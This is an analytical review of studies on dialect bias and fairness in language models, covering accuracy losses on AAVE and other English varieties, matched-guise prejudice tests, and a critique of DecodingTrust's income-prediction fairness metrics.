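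The human rewrites may have lost some precision. One replaced "encode the answer" with "wrap it up". If the original phrase told the model how to present its answer, the scoring program could have missed correct replies to the rewrite. Having AAVE speakers solve both versions would show how much harder the rewrites are.

Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, used a language model to rewrite Standard English questions. On the rewritten questions, GPT-4 Turbo's accuracy fell by 7.6 points in science and technology, 11.7 in the humanities and 14.2 in social science. When they converted the questions back to Standard English, 93.7% still had the same meaning. If GPT-4 Turbo could only guess among four options on the other 6.3%, that would explain about 4 of the 14 points lost in social science.

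GPT-4 Turbo also explained its answers in simpler language when the question was in AAVE. Zhou and colleagues treat this as a possible sign of bias. The model could also be matching the style of the question, and a readability score isn't enough to distinguish between the two explanations.

Some measures of a dialect gap count losses but not gains. *Analyzing Dialectical Biases in LLMs for Knowledge and Reasoning Benchmarks* (2025) rewrote questions in Chicano and Appalachian English but counted only those that a model had answered correctly in Standard English. On MMLU, models kept 89% to 95% of their right answers in Chicano English and 87% to 94% in Appalachian English. Suppose a model gets 800 of 1,000 questions right in Standard English, and the rewrite turns 40 right answers wrong and 40 wrong answers right. Its accuracy is still 80%, but this measure shows a 5% loss. Asking the Standard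 English questions a second time would show how much of the loss occurs without any change in dialect.

### Dialect gaps in 2026 models

Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, ran a modified version of ReDial on eight newer models, including GPT-5.5 and its smaller version. All eight did worse on AAVE. That is unlikely to be chance, but the models all answered the same rewritten questions, so a flaw in the rewrites would affect them all.

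Yang also tested a common explanation for the accuracy gap, that models split unfamiliar spellings into awkward tokens. AAVE text does need slightly more tokens per word. But when nine small models had to read both versions one character at a time, the gap widened for five and narrowed for four. How models split words therefore explains little of the gap, at least in models of this size.

*Lost in the Request* (Chen, Dutt and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed figures for a recent model. The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Terra on 400 questions about an email archive and on two benchmarks, ToolTalk and WorkBench, in which the model carries out requests with software tools. A program rewrote the requests in four varieties of English. The table gives the change in points, with the model's original score at the top of each column.

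| Rewrite | Email questions (92.8%) | ToolTalk (52.7%) | WorkBench (90.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian English | −3.9 | −14.7 | −1.9 |
| Colloquial Singapore English | −2.6 | −8.7 | −7.0 |
| Black South African English | −2.7 | 0.0 | −0.7 |
| Nigerian English | −2.7 | −6.8 | −0.4 |
| Standard English with grammatical slips | −1.8 | −9.3 | −4.1 |
| Standard English, grammatical | 0.0 | −4.8 | −2.6 |
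| Standard English, shortened | 0.0 | −9.0 | +4.1 |

The last two rows are controls, and they make the email results fairly convincing. Plain rewrites did not raise the error rate on the email task, while each of the four dialects raised it by 2.6 to 3.9 points. For Indian English, it rose by about half, from 7.2% to 11.1%. The model usually still received the email that contained the answer, so most of the extra errors came from how it read the request or the email.

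The ToolTalk results are harder to interpret because shortening a request in Standard English lowered scores by 9.0 points, slightly more than Singapore English did. Only the loss for Indian English is clearly larger than the losses from ordinary rewording.

The program applied as many documented features of each variety as it could, but few people write that way. Chen and colleagues call the results stress tests of the system and make no claims about speakers. People in India who write to an email assistant may use English much closer to the standard, so its performance may drop less for them.

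### Judging people by their dialect

A model can answer a dialect speaker's questions correctly and still describe the speaker less favorably. Researchers in the 1960s developed the matched-guise test to measure this kind of bias in people. As *Aligning to What?* (2025) explains, participants hear the same passage in two accents, or "guises", and answer questions about each speaker. The content is the same, so any difference in their answers should come from the accent.

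Hofmann and colleagues adapted the test to language models in a 2024 article in *Nature*. They showed a model a tweet in AAVE or a version with the same meaning in Standard English, and examined which traits it attributed to the writer. The comparison for a trait such as "lazy" can be written as

average over pairs of log₂ [ P(trait | AAVE version) / P(trait | standard version) ]

If a model gives "lazy" a probability of 2% after the AAVE tweet and 1% after the standard one, that pair scores 1. A model whose predictions don't depend on dialect scores about zero on average.

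According to the summary in *Dialect vs Demographics*, the models described African Americans fairly positively when the prompt named their race, but judged them negatively when only the dialect implied it. The contrast was especially strong in models trained with human feedback, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A model can therefore appear unbiased on a test that names the group and still be prejudiced. The positive descriptions may not hold for every model, because all the models in *Aligning to What?* were unfavourable to African Americans even when the prompt named them.

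Newer tests have also found prejudice against dialect. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) examined how ten models describe people in the context of housing. All ten associated AAVE and Nigerian Pidgin with more negative adjectives than Standard American English, and the associations were generally most negative for Nigerian Pidgin.

The models might respond negatively to informal writing in general, since the Standard English tweets in a widely used collection are rewrites of AAVE originals and may be more formal. Abdullah and Orji's results suggest that informality is not the full explanation, because the models associated AAVE and Nigerian Pidgin with different stereotypes. Negative adjectives are only indirect evidence about decisions. To test housing decisions, researchers could give a model complete applications that differ only in dialect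 and count the rejections.

The form of the question affects measured bias too. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026) had models rate the writers of paired tweets, either one at a time or together, and found more dialect bias when they were rated together. An employer who asks a model to rank applicants may therefore get more biased results than one who asks it to score each applicant separately.

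### Agreement with stereotypes

*DecodingTrust* tested open prejudice by asking the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 whether they agreed with stereotypes. Wang and colleagues combined 16 topics, three wordings and 24 groups into 1,152 statements, and collected 25 replies to each. The score is the share of replies that agree. With an ordinary system prompt, both models rejected most of the statements.

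The exceptions show that the score doesn't always measure prejudice. GPT-4 never agreed that "Homosexuals have HIV", but agreed with the same statement about women 17% of the time and about men 35% of the time. Agreeing is correct if the sentence means "some men have HIV". GPT-4 may have refused the version about homosexuals because developers had trained it to be careful with that stereotype.

Newer small models still give few stereotyped replies to ordinary prompts, and Kini and colleagues found about the same rate after fine-tuning on written-out reasoning (4.5%) as before it (4.9%). These prompts name the group, so low rates are weak evidence about prejudice that only a dialect would trigger.

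### Predicting incomes when the base rates change

*DecodingTrust* also tested whether the models treat men and women alike when predicting income. Each prompt described one person from Adult, a standard collection of personal records, giving their age, education, job, sex and other details. The model had to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year.

Wang and colleagues report two measures of unfairness. The demographic parity difference compares how often the model predicts a high income for each group:

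| P(predicts high, given a man) − P(predicts high, given a woman) |

The equalized odds difference also uses the true incomes. It is the larger of two gaps between men and women, one in the share of high earners whom the model identifies and the other in the share of low earners whom it mistakes for high earners.

Suppose there are 100 men and 100 women, and half of each group have high incomes. A model makes these predictions:

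| | High earners it predicts as high | Low earners it predicts as high | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 45 of 50 | 15 of 50 | 80% |
| Women | 35 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 80% |

The model predicts a high income for 60 men and 40 women, so the demographic parity difference is 0.20. The equalized odds difference is also 0.20. Comparing only accuracy would miss this bias, because the model's errors overestimate men's incomes and underestimate women's, which leaves an accuracy gap of zero.

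Wang and colleagues built test sets of 200 people that differed in their base rate gap, which is the share of men with high incomes minus the share of women with high incomes. A gap of 0 means the shares are equal, and a gap of 1 means every man has a high income and no woman does. The table shows results without solved examples.

| Base rate gap | GPT-3.5 accuracy | Parity difference | Odds difference | GPT-4 accuracy | Parity difference | Odds difference |
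|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63.5% | 0.17 | 0.20 | 72.5% | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 68.5% | 0.31 | 0.19 | 78.5% | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 73.0% | 0.46 | 0.49 | 85.5% | 0.71 | 0.95 |

They conclude that GPT-4 is more accurate but less fair on unbalanced data, and that accuracy and fairness trade off. The bottom row can't support this. When every man has a high income and no woman does, a perfect model has a parity difference of 1, the worst possible score. With equal numbers of men and women,

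accuracy = (1 + parity difference) / 2

This gives 73.0% for GPT-3.5 and 85.5% for GPT-4, exactly the published figures. The "unfairness" in that row is therefore accuracy under another name.

The odds difference is also undefined in that row, because there are no high-earning women or low-earning men to compare with. If the software counted the missing rates as zero, GPT-4's score of 0.95 means only that it identified 95% of the high-earning men.

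Fairness measures generally conflict when base rates differ, as Rozado (2026) points out in a report for the Manhattan Institute, a think tank. In the top row, men and women have high incomes equally often, so this conflict doesn't arise. Both models still predicted high incomes much more often for one sex than for the other, which is evidence of bias. But with about 100 people of each sex, the margin of error is roughly ±0.14, so the results don't show whether GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 is fairer.

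### What a few balanced examples did

Wang and colleagues then put 32 solved examples in the prompt and tested on data with equal base rates. With balanced examples, the parity difference was 0.03 for GPT-3.5 and 0.10 for GPT-4. When every man in the examples had a high income and no woman did, it rose to 0.12 and 0.28. They conclude that 32 skewed examples are enough to make the predictions less fair.

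Balanced examples reduced the gap from the scores without examples, 0.17 and 0.21, and lowered accuracy by at most two points. This result is clearer than any harm from skewed examples. Even the most skewed examples left GPT-3.5 with a smaller gap than no examples did, and GPT-4's gap rose by an amount that could be chance.

In another test, the base rate gap in the test data was 0.5 and the number of balanced examples varied. The published row for zero balanced examples repeats the figures for a base rate gap of 1, which makes the benefit look too large. For that row, this table instead uses the figures for a gap of 0.5 from the earlier test.

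| Balanced examples | GPT-3.5 accuracy | Parity difference | Odds difference | GPT-4 accuracy | Parity difference | Odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 68.5% | 0.31 | 0.19 | 78.5% | 0.47 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 67.5% | 0.25 | 0.08 | 78.0% | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| 32 | 63.5% | 0.19 | 0.10 | 75.0% | 0.30 | 0.13 |

Sixteen examples lowered GPT-4's parity difference by 0.09, although the published table implies a drop of 0.33. The odds difference is the better guide here, since even perfect predictions would have a parity difference of 0.5. The odds difference fell for both models, so balanced examples seem to help. With 32 examples, accuracy also fell by 3.5 to 5 points. These are 2023 models and the test has only 200 people, so the sizes of the effects matter less than their direction.

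### Whether a shift widens the gap

Very little of this evidence shows whether a shift makes an existing bias worse. Testing that requires four scores on matched items, one for each of two groups before and after the same change. ReDial has only two scores, because the dialect is itself the change. The income tests used different sets of people at each base rate, so they don't compare the same items before and after a shift.

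*MGSM-Pro* (2026) comes closer to measuring bias when inputs shift, by changing the names and numbers in mathematics problems that exist in several languages. Every model tested lost a larger share of its accuracy in languages with little training data than in languages with plenty, though Gemini 3.0 Flash was more robust than Gemini 2.5 Flash.

A model can lose a larger share of its accuracy in one language than in another while the gap between them stays the same. If accuracy falls from 90% to 84% in one language and from 60% to 54% in another, the gap stays at 30 points, but the losses are 6.7% and 10% of the original accuracy. Evaluators should therefore publish all four scores.

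In medicine, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues found that their edits to patients' messages affected men and women unequally, although overall accuracy stayed the same. But the evidence is thin. With 208 messages, half of them from women, and an edit that changes the advice in 10% of cases, the two groups' losses in accuracy would have to differ by about 9 percentage points to be distinguishable from chance. Combining results from several edits and models helps, but it doesn't add patients.

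ReDial would be a good starting point for a proper test. Lin and colleagues added typing errors only to the Standard English questions. Adding equally severe errors to the AAVE versions, and checking that both versions could still be solved, would complete the set of four scores, one for each dialect with and without errors. If the errors changed whether the model was right on 15% of the questions in each version, 1,216 questions would be enough to detect a widening of the gap between dialects of a little over 3 points.
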